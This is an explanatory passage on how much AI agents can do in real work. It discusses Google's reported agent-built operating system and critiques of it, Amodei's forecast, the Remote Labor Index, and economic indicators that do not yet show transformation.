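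An experiment at Google shows how much instruction agents may still need from people. In May 2026, the company reported that a team of agents had built an operating system, the basic software that runs a computer, for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, accept the result as further evidence that agents can make progress on some kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. But the single prompt the agents were given was many thousands of lines long, and Google did not release the prompt, the code or the records of the run. The agents may also have copied existing code, since simple operating systems are common student projects. Writing instructions that long can take up much of the time that the agents save.

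Amodei's own forecast is more optimistic. He told Patel that models could earn AI companies trillions of dollars without learning on the job. However, he assumed that companies would keep scaling up existing methods, so he was not describing a world stuck with the models of February 2026. He also said those models were not yet the "country of geniuses in a data center" that he expected within a few years.

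The Remote Labor Index can't show how well the latest models would do in real jobs, because each of its projects comes with a complete brief. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between such fully specified tasks and messy real work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting advanced AI. The best attempts to measure this gap are still unusual experiments, such as a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. These experiments are closer to Patel's idea of a job than any benchmark is, but a few small businesses can't represent the whole economy.

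National statistics don't yet settle the question either. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows 12 indicators of economic transformation and found no decisive evidence of it as of July 2026. That result fits both Patel's explanation, that the models lack essential abilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor's, that companies have barely begun to adapt. It also predates the models that more than doubled the completion rate on freelance projects. A halt in model progress would eventually distinguish the two explanations. If output kept rising for years afterwards, slow adoption must have been holding it back, but if it soon levelled off despite heavy investment in integration, the models probably lacked essential abilities.
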